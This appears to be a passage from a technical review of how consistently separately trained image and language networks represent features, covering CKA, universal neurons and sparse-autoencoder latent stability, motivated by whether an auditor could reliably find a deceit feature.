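Mehrer and colleagues also averaged the activations for the 100 images in each category and compared the arrangement of the ten averages across networks. In the final layer, consistency was 0.88 for the averages and 0.44 for single images. Averaging might raise any score by removing noise, so as a check they averaged random groups of 100 images, and those scores mostly fell between 0.14 and 0.81. In deeper layers, the distances between images of the same category became less consistent across networks, at about the same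 rate as the full set of distances.

The category "cat" is surely more abstract than the details that distinguish one photograph of a cat from another. So within the deepest layer, the abstract information was the reproducible part, and the networks differed in the details. This is unsurprising, because the networks were trained to separate cats from trucks, but not to arrange the cat photographs in any particular way. Mehrer and colleagues also made the networks more alike by adding a constraint. With dropout, which randomly silences units during training, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44 to 65 percent at the best setting.

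On this evidence, the unstable features are those that training doesn't determine, however abstract they are. It's not obvious whether deceit is one of them. Nobody labels ordinary text for deceit the way researchers label photographs for cats, but a language model that can't follow a liar's story will predict the next word badly.

### From image networks to language models

Kapoor and colleagues compared convolutional image networks from two families, ResNets and VGGs, in pairs that differed in their random seed. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth on all three of their measures. It also declined with depth in vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models. In brain scans of four volunteers who looked at the same 1,000 photographs, agreement between people fell from the first visual area to the higher ones.

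Deep layers in separately trained networks were still clearly related. Kapoor and colleagues report agreement above 0.5 there, although permutation, the strictest measure, went as low as 0.20 in one layer of a ResNet. Procrustes scores were nearly as high as regression scores, so a rotation accounts for most of the difference between two seeds that regression can remove. A rotation is harmless for our purposes because it preserves all of a layer's distances and angles. The disagreement that remains after the best rotation should concern anyone interpreting these networks, and it grows with depth.

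The gap in agreement between early and late layers grows further on unfamiliar images. Kapoor and colleagues tested the convolutional networks on 17 altered datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and images with inverted colours. Early layers agreed about as well as before, while late layers diverged. This matters to an auditor, because a deceit feature is most useful in situations that nobody anticipated. But the late layers still agreed well on the datasets where the networks recognised the objects. Some of the divergence therefore probably comes from networks failing at the task in different ways, and we can't conclude that they differ in how they represent objects they recognise.

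The pattern did not hold in a language model. Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model that its developers trained from several seeds, on sentences from a standard test of similarity in meaning. Agreement between the copies stayed high across the layers. The experiment covered only one small model and one set of sentences, but that model is the closest of those compared to the networks in which anyone would look for deceit. The result does not support the idea that deeper layers are less stable, although depth may be a poor measure of abstraction in language models.

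*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a steep decline in similarity between models. The researchers gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and recorded each model's activations at the last token of each problem. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

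These models differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data as well as in seed, so the result doesn't show how much a deep layer would change if only the seed did. Late layers prepare the output, which differs between models with different vocabularies. The drop to 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with Usama and Chang's separate breakdown by depth, which gives 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones.

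### High scores for unrelated networks

A low score may come from redundancy or the choice of distance, as we have seen. High scores can mislead too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA is well above zero even for two layers that have nothing to do with each other. With few inputs and many units, some units in one network will correlate with some in the other by luck, and CKA adds up all the squared correlations. For unrelated layers of d uncorrelated, equally variable units, the score on n inputs is roughly

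d / (n + d).

With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.5. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 100,000 inputs. The units in real layers are correlated, which lowers the effective d, but the problem remains. Statistical corrections can help but don't remove it entirely. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA from a limited sample is free of bias, and proposes a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

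Gröger and colleagues identify another source of inflated scores. Researchers often don't know which layers of two different models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs to compare, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by luck alone.

CKA also runs together agreement on categories and agreement on single items. This is the criticism in *Dogs aren’t Cars*, whose results won both tracks of a 2026 competition on representational alignment. Suppose that the differences between ten category averages make up half the variance in a layer and spread evenly over nine dimensions, and that differences within categories make up the other half and spread over 90 further dimensions. Let two networks agree perfectly about the averages and not at all about the single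 images. Given plenty of images, their CKA is

(0.25/9) / (0.25/9 + 0.25/90) = 0.91.

Two layers can disagree completely on half their variance with little effect on the CKA score. This is because CKA squares the variance in each dimension, which gives more weight to variance concentrated in a few dimensions than to the same amount spread over many.

*Dogs aren't Cars* found that the image models that agreed most closely by CKA were the ones with the lowest capacity. The paper proposes that small models are too limited to learn anything idiosyncratic, so they rely on the category structure that any competent classifier has. When the test images were all dogs of various breeds, that structure was absent and the differences between architectures became visible. These results fit well with what Mehrer and colleagues found in 2020. They also mean that a high CKA score for a deep layer is decent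 evidence of shared broad categories but quite weak evidence of anything finer.

None of these measures works well for concepts that lie on strongly curved surfaces, according to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026). Nobody has shown that abstract concepts lie on such surfaces more often than low-level ones do, but if they do, layer scores would understate how similarly networks represent abstract concepts.

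### Do large models converge?

Some researchers expect abstract content to become more stable as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the reality behind their data. Its evidence came from pairs such as photographs and their captions. When a vision model represented two photographs similarly, a language model tended to represent their captions similarly, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

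Comparing a vision model with a language model is arguably a better test of abstraction than layer depth. Pixels and words share no surface form, so any similarity between the two models' representations must have something to do with content.

The trouble is that large models have wide layers and many of them, and both inflate the scores. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrated each score against chance. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that mismatched pairs rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

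(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. When a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, they also take the best score for every shuffle, so that luck in the search counts equally on both sides.

After calibration, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that use all the distances or correlations. It survived for *mutual nearest neighbours*, which finds the k inputs closest to a given input in each network and computes the overlap between the two sets. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however wide the layers are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

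*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the inputs in each network into a single tree, choosing the links that make the total length as short as possible, and counts the links the two trees share.

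One study compared 12 language models with 17 vision transformers on 1,024 images with text. All 204 pairs agreed significantly better than chance on both neighbours and tree links, and agreement generally increased with model size. Pairs that scored higher on one measure nearly always scored higher on the other (rank correlation 0.968), so the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of the common links to agree as well. They weighted each by

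exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and τ here sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, the scores kept 83 percent or more of their original value. At τ = 0.1, where a 10 percent difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, they kept 35 to 39 percent, and at τ = 0.01 less than 6 percent. The scores were bound to fall, since tightening the tolerance can only lower the weights. It is more telling that the growth of agreement with model size also faded, for neighbours and tree links alike.

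So two very different networks can group the same inputs together but place them at different distances from each other. If the same is true of single features, an explanation that describes which texts a feature groups together is more likely to carry over than one that depends on exactly how strongly the feature responds to each text. These studies don't compare abstract with low-level content. They also don't compare deep layers with shallow ones, because they take the best score over all pairs of layers.

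### Trained and untrained networks

Networks can agree even before they are trained. Usama and Chang compared untrained versions of their 14 language models, which had random weights, and found that they agreed more than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Kapoor and colleagues found the reverse in convolutional image networks, where training multiplied the average Procrustes score by about 2.5 in the first half of the network and by about 6 in the second half.

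| | Usama and Chang | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 14 language models from eight families | ResNets and VGGs |
| Main difference within a pair | architecture and size, plus data once trained | seed |
| Inputs | 800 reasoning problems | photographs |
| Activations | last token of the problem | centre of each feature map |
| Measure | CKA | correlation after the best rotation, with cross-validation |
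| Untrained networks | agree more | agree less |

Kapoor and colleagues also followed Pythia language models through training, and found that agreement between seeds emerged early and peaked after about 8 to 10 billion of the 300 billion tokens. By their method, then, language models also gain agreement from training, so the contrast between language and vision doesn't explain the difference between the two tests' results. The variety of models in the other test can't explain it either, because mixing architectures should make untrained models less alike.

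The measure probably accounts for some of the gap. The models that Usama and Chang compared have layers thousands of units wide, so with 800 problems the chance level of CKA may be high. Kapoor and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using cross-validation. But chance can't be the full explanation, because Usama and Chang also measured the overlap of nearest neighbours, where the chance level is below 1 percent, and the untrained models still scored higher, at 0.592 against 0.435.

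A likelier reason is that untrained networks preserve similarities already present in their inputs. Random weights mix the input without regard to meaning, and this tends to keep similar inputs similar. The 800 problems come from four benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice science, which differ in wording and format. Two untrained models could easily both represent a pair of mathematics problems as similar simply because both problems are full of numerals. Training would then make the models' representations less alike as each model learned its own way of solving the problems.

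Whatever the exact cause, an untrained network has not learned any concepts, including deceit. If such networks can score 0.864, then neither a high score for a layer nor the drop to 0.612 shows whether two networks have learned the same abstract features.

### Do hard tasks force agreement?

According to contravariance theory, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two solutions must be more alike. This gives a reason to expect separately trained networks to agree. Yamins and Nayebi turn this idea into theorems. They call two layers *weakly aligned* if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one into the other, and *strongly aligned* if their individual units match except for rescaling.

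Their first theorem shows that weak alignment can imply strong alignment. A ReLU gives a unit's response a kink at zero. Suppose a linear map connects two networks just before their ReLUs and another connects them at the next layer. Linear maps can't create or remove kinks, so the kinks must fall in the same places in both networks. Every unit whose kink affects the task must therefore have a counterpart in the other network. If meeting a given standard on the task takes at least m such units in a layer of width d, at least m/d of the layer's units match. For example, if the task needs 300 units in a layer of 400, at least three quarters of them match.

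The second result, called *zippering*, is that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and no layer contains redundant units, then the layer before it is strongly aligned, and so is every earlier layer. This can fail for exceptional weights, but they make up a negligible part of all possible weights. In the approximate version, each step back towards the input can magnify the mismatch at the last layer. When this happens, the guarantee is strongest for the deepest layers, so the most abstract layers should be the most dependable.

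Mehrer and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues observed the opposite in image networks. The theorems set only a minimum, and early layers could exceed it for other reasons, such as the edges common to all photographs. The result is probably not just an effect of RSA giving lower scores to networks with duplicate units, because linear regression ignores duplicates and its scores also decline with depth. The remaining possible explanation is that real networks violate the assumption that no units are redundant. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks probably use a fair share of their units, though they acknowledge that this has yet to be measured.

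The timing of agreement is a more serious problem for the idea that the demands of the task make networks alike, because networks should then become more alike as they get better at the task. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement appears in the first epoch, which is one pass through the training data, long before accuracy levels off. They attribute this to the statistics of the images, the architecture and the early dynamics of training. The networks that Mehrer and colleagues trained agreed most after the first epoch and then grew less alike as their accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between agreement and accuracy.

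This doesn't refute the theorems, which concern finished solutions, not how networks reach them. A network may also learn much of what a task requires in one pass through a large dataset, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their measures might miss subtle changes later in training. But the finding still weakens the case for applying the theorems to real networks. If most of the agreement appears before the networks have solved the task, something other than the scarcity of solutions produced it.

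Usama and Chang provide mixed evidence on the same point. On school mathematics, their models agreed more on problems that most of them solved (0.89) than on problems that most of them failed (0.76), as one would expect if there are few correct methods. On science questions and questions about common misconceptions, the models agreed more on those that most of them failed. After seeing this result, Usama and Chang suggested that these subjects allow several good lines of reasoning.

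Differences caused by earlier training can also persist after networks are trained on the same task. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, gave pairs of small networks identical starting weights and taught them to recognise handwritten digits, one learning 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other the reverse. Both then received the same training on all ten digits. After 50,000 further updates, their accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points on average, yet their mean CKA over two layers was only 0.81. Contravariance theory might allow for this difference because recognising digits is an easy task. In a related experiment with 10,000 updates, Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the frozen activations. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers performed within half a percentage point of each other on the two networks, so information about the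 digits was about equally easy to read out even though the layers differed.

### Where a single feature disappears

All these scores describe a layer as a whole, and they weight each feature by its variance over the test inputs, or by the square of that variance. For example, two networks might have layers that each contain 100 independent directions with equal variance. If 99 of the directions are the same, but the hundredth represents deceit in one network and something unrelated in the other, their CKA is 0.99. In practice the score would be even closer to 1, because deceit is rare and contributes less variance than the average direction. If none of the test sentences involves deceit, the deceit direction may contribute nothing.

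*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) introduces a finer score, which measures how similarly a group of models represents a single input. A researcher could use it to check whether models differ more in how they represent a story of betrayal than in how they represent a shopping list. But each of those texts activates many features at once, and the score would not show which features the models represent differently.

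A low CKA score is no better than a high one for determining whether the two networks share a direction for deceit. If they shared only 10 of their 100 directions, their CKA would be 0.10, but the direction for deceit could still be among those 10.

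## Comparing single neurons and features between networks

To find out whether two networks share a particular feature, researchers take a neuron or latent from one network, search the other for the unit that responds most like it, and record how closely the two match. Each feature gets its own result, so in principle researchers can sort the results by kind of feature. Few studies do this, and they sort only the features that researchers managed to label.

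### Matching neurons in image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) named the tendency of separately trained networks to learn similar features. They trained four copies of an AlexNet-based image network from different random seeds, and each reached about 59 percent accuracy. They compared neurons in the five convolutional layers by correlating the neurons' responses to the same photographs.

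They first looked for one-to-one matches between neurons. Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, while others had no close match. The share of neurons without a counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17 percent in the first layer to 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third and 92 percent in the fourth, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth. If deeper layers represent more abstract features, this broadly supports the claim that abstract features are less stable.

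But a neuron can lack a counterpart even though the other network represents the same thing. Li and colleagues imagine one network that covers the subspace of human faces with six neurons and another that covers it with five. One-to-one matching would pair the sixth neuron with something almost unrelated. So they also tried one-to-many matching, in which they predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predictions that used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second were not much worse than predictions that used them all. For many-to-many matching, they clustered the neurons of both networks together. In the first layer, for example, four neurons in each network spanned roughly the same four-dimensional subspace. Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small subspaces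 but not the particular directions that span them.

The clearest evidence for that conclusion comes from the first two layers, where features are low-level, so a detector for edges or colours can lack a fixed direction too. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why. Poor fitting may have been the reason, since Kapoor and colleagues later found fairly good linear predictions in the deep layers of other image networks.

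Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced the clustering with an exact definition. Let z_v be the list of neuron v's responses to a set of images. A group of neurons X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every neuron x in X satisfies

dist(z_x, span(z_Y)) ≤ ε‖z_x‖,

and the same holds with X and Y swapped. In other words, each neuron in either group is a weighted sum of the neurons in the other group, up to a relative error of ε. To find the largest match, an algorithm starts with both layers whole, deletes every neuron that the other side can't reproduce, and repeats this until no more deletions are necessary.

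In most convolutional layers of the deeper networks, hardly any neurons could be matched between networks. Agreement was often higher near the input and the output, but Wang and colleagues discount both results. Filters near the input have few parameters, so they lie in a low-dimensional space where matches are easy to find, and the last layers of two accurate networks have to be similar because their outputs are. Even in these early and late layers, they found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups.

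This test is severe. A neuron fails it at ε = 0.3 even if the other network's neurons account for 90 percent of its squared response, because the relative error is then √0.1, or about 0.32. Each deletion also leaves fewer neurons with which to reproduce the rest. The networks could therefore share a good deal of information even when the result is near zero, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks really differ or the measure is a bad one. Neither they nor Li and colleagues sorted neurons by what the neurons respond to, so both studies provide evidence about abstract features only to the extent that deeper layers represent more abstract features.

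### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Language models make the sorting easier because a researcher can check a neuron's responses against the text. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the other copy's layer, which measures how well arbitrary directions would match. They called a neuron *universal* if the average difference across the four copies was above 0.5.

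Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The proportion was similar in Pythia-160m and reached 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families:

- *Unigram* neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word and are mostly in the first two layers. They include *alphabet* neurons, which respond to a letter and to tokens that begin with it. There are universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
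- *Previous-token* neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
- *Position* neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. They are concentrated in the first three layers.
- *Syntax* neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms, and occur throughout the network.
- *Semantic* neurons respond to a topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan.

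The first three families are clearly low-level, and unigram neurons were the most common type. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a count for each family, though, so we can't say what share of the universal neurons is low-level. To compare the kinds, we'd also need to know how many neurons of each kind failed to recur, and nobody has sorted the other 97,000. If 70 percent of universal neurons respond to particular tokens, for example, and 70 percent of all neurons do too, then the two kinds are equally likely to recur. Near-duplicates also complicate the count, because several neurons in one network often respond to the same word.

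The neurons that failed are also not necessarily lost features. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally respond strongly, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. The responses of the others tend to follow a bell curve, which suggests that each mixes several features. A feature for secrecy could therefore exist in all five copies but be spread over a different set of neurons in each.

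Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. A quarter of the way through, 4.7 percent of neurons were already universal, and by three quarters this had risen to 5.7 percent. More than 80 percent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The proportion that stayed universal was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lower in the early middle ones.

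Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium raise or lower the probability of some set of output tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. These neurons are deep in the network but closely tied to the vocabulary, so their persistence across networks does not show that abstract features are stable.

Nandan and colleagues also tested what universal neurons do by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to all the other neurons, even though the others make up about 94 percent of neurons. The effect was largest in the first layer, where unigram neurons are common. GPT-2 evidently depends heavily on some reproducible low-level neurons. It may depend just as heavily on abstract features that no single neuron represents, but this experiment can't detect such features.

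### Matching latents between language models

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to undo this mixing, so their latents should be better candidates for matching. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in one model with the latent in another whose activity on the same tokens correlated most strongly with its own. They then tested whether the paired latents' directions were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main score, SVCCA, reduces each set of directions to its most important dimensions, finds the weighted sums of these dimensions that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations.

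The middle layers matched best. Early and late layers scored lower, and the first layer did no better than random pairs. In convolutional image networks, by contrast, the earliest layers are usually the most alike. Lan and colleagues suggest that the early layers of language models have little content to compare and that the late ones are too specialised.

They also grouped latents by meaning and scored each group. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each model family, with the average score for randomly shuffled pairs in brackets.

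| Group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions, arguably the most abstract group here, rank first in Pythia and second in Gemma. Countries, which are more concrete, rank second in Pythia, but their score in Gemma isn't significantly better than chance. These results suggest but don't establish that abstract features do at least as well as concrete ones.

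The problem is that Lan and colleagues assigned a latent to "emotions" if its strongest activations included a word from a list. Among the 24 pairs in Pythia, the most common words in the smaller model were "free" and "pain", with four latents each. A latent that fires on the word "pain" may be no more abstract than one that fires on "Tor". Some of the emotion groups are also small, and there is no group of spelling or punctuation latents to compare them with.

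As a control, Lan and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights and found little similarity to those trained on the real model. The text alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the agreement, although this control doesn't show how similar autoencoders trained on two random networks would be to each other.

### Features that are easy to name

Before computing these scores, Lan and colleagues removed every latent with a space, a line break or a common punctuation mark among its top five activations. They also required the two latents in a pair to share at least one word among their strongest tokens, and they removed latents that shared a partner. These filters left 10 to 30 percent of the pairs in most comparisons, and the scores rose considerably.

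The filter removes low-level features such as comma detectors, but it probably removes abstract ones too. Lan and colleagues point out that a language model can gather information about a whole phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it. One latent might fire on an exclamation mark because a name came before it, and another because the sentence was about food. Requiring a shared word is also more likely to exclude abstract features than low-level ones. If one model's secrecy latent fires most strongly on "classified" and another's on "undisclosed", the pair is discarded even if both latents respond to the same idea.

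Gurnee and colleagues could classify unigram and syntax neurons with several hundred automatic tests, but for semantic neurons they had only the source of each text and a rough list of topics. They acknowledge that they missed many interpretable neurons as a result.

Such differences can make abstract features appear less stable than low-level ones when both are equally stable. Suppose half of the features of each kind recur in a second network. If a method recognises 90 percent of the recurring low-level features but only 30 percent of the recurring abstract ones, the measured recurrence rates will be 45 percent for low-level features and 15 percent for abstract ones.

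*Model stitching* is one way to avoid matching features by name. It fits a linear map (plus a constant) from one model's activations to another's, then uses that map to transfer features. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred sparse autoencoder features this way in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They found that semantic and structural features transferred noticeably differently, so an average over a whole dictionary can hide a difference between the two kinds.

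### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training a single dictionary for several models at once, in this case four small language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same 32,768 latents. For a given piece of text, the four encoders jointly select which 128 latents are active half the time, and one randomly chosen model's encoder selects them alone the other half. The loss trains each model's latents to reconstruct its own activations and those of the other three.

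The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate autoencoders did. When latents were then selected using each model alone, an average of 59 out of 128 were the same across all four models. The activity of latents in the shared dictionary also correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as that of latents from separate autoencoders matched afterwards.

Part of this agreement arises because the training rewards it. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the reward for rebuilding other models' activations lowered the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. So the result shows that one set of features can describe four models well, but not that four researchers working separately would find that set.

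The search for latents that belong to only one model is more informative. Ognev and colleagues counted a model as using a latent if it selected the latent for at least 0.1 percent of tokens. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed specific to one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 22 percent of these still did, because many turned out to be shared and many others fell below the threshold. They then took 66 latents that still looked specific and showed little or no correlation between models, and examined the encoders' responses without the limit of 128. Only 24 of the 66 responded in a single model. A rare concept such as deceit could likewise easily look specific to one model because the sample contained too few examples of it.

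Ognev and colleagues also compared written descriptions. For each of 90 latents, they labelled each model's strongest activations separately, and for 88 of them all four labels expressed the same concept. The sample contained 24 latents for words, 51 for phrases or syntax and 15 for abstract topics or patterns of discourse. With only two exceptions overall, at least 13 of the 15 abstract latents got consistent labels. However, most of the latents were chosen partly because their activity already correlated well between models. The result therefore suggests that abstract latents that fire alike across models tend to get the same description, but it doesn't show whether abstract latents fire alike as often as low-level ones.

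A search that started from concepts was less successful. Ognev and colleagues took 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability work, wrote eight pairs of contrasting texts for each, and looked for latents that separated the pairs in all four models. Most candidates failed, often because on other texts they activated most strongly for a related topic rather than the concept itself. The six that survived include latents for positive appraisal, negative feeling and hedged claims. This suggests that looking up a deceit latent by name may not work, though a failure here could mean that the dictionary lacks the feature, that the texts were poor, or that the models really differ.

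Steering gave the clearest contrast between kinds of latent. Ognev and colleagues strengthened 12 latents in each model and had a language model judge whether the concept appeared in the output, without knowing which texts were steered. Latents for geological strata and for writing in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religious discourse, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and the years in citations did not work in any model at any strength. If stability means that a feature has the same usable effect in every model, the topic latents were more stable. But a latent that fails in all four models is also consistent, and it may only detect a token without helping to produce one. Writing in capitals, which worked in all four models, is also about as close to surface form as a feature can be.

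### The same feature in different languages

Researchers can use translation to test features within a single network. Translating a sentence changes nearly all of its tokens but mostly preserves its meaning, so a feature tied to meaning should stay active while features tied to spelling change. Templeton and colleagues saw this in many of the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In this example, the more abstract features were more widely shared across languages. Features for smallness and for opposites were used in all three, while separate features determined the language of the answer. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers and larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

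Ognev and colleagues found a latent for positive appraisal that responded to both English and French test sentences in all four models, even though the dictionary was trained on English text. Strengthening another latent, for geological strata, made Gemma 3 favour words such as "sedimentary" and Qwen3 favour their Chinese equivalents. Comparing the output words alone would have made the two models appear to disagree.

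These results are partly true by definition. We call a feature abstract because many surface forms share it, so we should expect it to stay active when the surface form changes. A feature could also respond to smallness in every language and still have a different direction, or no single counterpart, in a network trained from another seed. Conversely, features tied to particular languages can be quite reproducible between seeds. For example, the universal neurons in GPT-2 include many that fire on any text that isn't English. The evidence from translation does show that, at least for smallness, Claude 3.5 Haiku has something more definite than a loose collection of word-specific features. This counts against one version of the strong claim, which says that such a collection is all a network has where we see a concept.

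## Retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same network

When a sparse autoencoder doesn't find a feature in a second network, either that network lacks the feature or the autoencoder missed it. Training two autoencoders on the same network rules out the first possibility. Their dictionaries also share coordinates, so researchers can compare feature directions by cosine similarity.

### Pairing latents across two dictionaries

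The simplest way to match a latent with one in a second dictionary is to choose the latent there with the highest cosine similarity, but several latents can then have the same match. The *Hungarian algorithm* instead matches latents one-to-one, maximizing the total similarity across all pairs.

Suppose that latents a₁ and a₂ in the first dictionary have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with b₁ in the second, and that both have a similarity of 0.1 with b₂. If each latent is matched to its most similar counterpart, both match b₁ and both count as recurring. The Hungarian algorithm instead maximizes total similarity across one-to-one pairs, so it pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0 rather than 0.9. Only a₁ then counts as recurring, because the similarity between a₂ and b₂ is far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

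The choice between the two methods hardly matters in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues applied both, and the resulting sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 percent. The choice of what to compare matters more. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the dictionary directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also compare the encoder's weights, which determine when a latent fires. Paulo and Belrose call a latent *shared* only if both comparisons match it to the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7, so their percentages are lower than a looser definition would give.

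### How many latents return

By this strict definition, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents shared 42 percent of them on one block of Pythia-160m. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent. Most latents had either a close copy in the other autoencoder or nothing much like them. Paulo and Belrose call the latents without a match *orphans*.

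A latent with no counterpart in a second dictionary might still have one in a third, so the researchers trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160m, each with a different random seed. About 35 percent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

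Overlap fell when the autoencoder had more latents or when more of them could fire at once, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. The low figure for Llama may therefore be due as much to the autoencoder's large dictionary as to the model.

Many orphans are intelligible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored the description by how well it predicted where the latent fires. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some orphans also scored well. One, for articles and other common words in formal and legal language, scored 0.91, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.27. Another, for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87. Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for their high scores, so we can't tell from them how common such orphans are. Still, an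 auditor who finds no latent for deceit in one dictionary has learned little about whether another run would contain one.

The legal register example is also much more abstract than the abbreviation example, but Paulo and Belrose did not sort the orphans by abstractness.

### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues did sort them, so their study is the most direct test of the question. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The latent's *reappearance probability* is this count divided by 95. They call a latent *stable* if its probability is 0.95 or more (at least 91 matches) and *unstable* if it is 0.05 or less (at most 4 matches).

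The average was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable and somewhat under a tenth were unstable. More training did not eliminate the unstable ones, which still made up about 8 percent of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

To see what the two groups represent, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents, kept the descriptions that predicted firing reasonably well, and checked them for certain words. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contain each word, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

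| Word | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9 ± 3.0 | 11.3 ± 0.8 |
| starting | 27.6 ± 2.7 | 5.2 ± 0.5 |
| letter | 10.8 ± 1.9 | 3.7 ± 0.5 |
| phrase | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.1 |
| expression | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 5.8 ± 0.6 |
| construction | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 6.0 ± 0.6 |

The unstable latents include the one for "Tor" and others for names beginning with "Mc" or "Mac". The stable ones include latents for "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, and words related to peace and calm. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new ones as stable or unstable from the text alone.

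Unstable latents also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues silenced a random set of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable latents because each fires on only 0.18 percent of tokens on average, against 0.44 percent for a stable one. By these averages, the unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set. Yet silencing the unstable set barely changed how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rebuilt ones, while silencing the stable set did far more damage.

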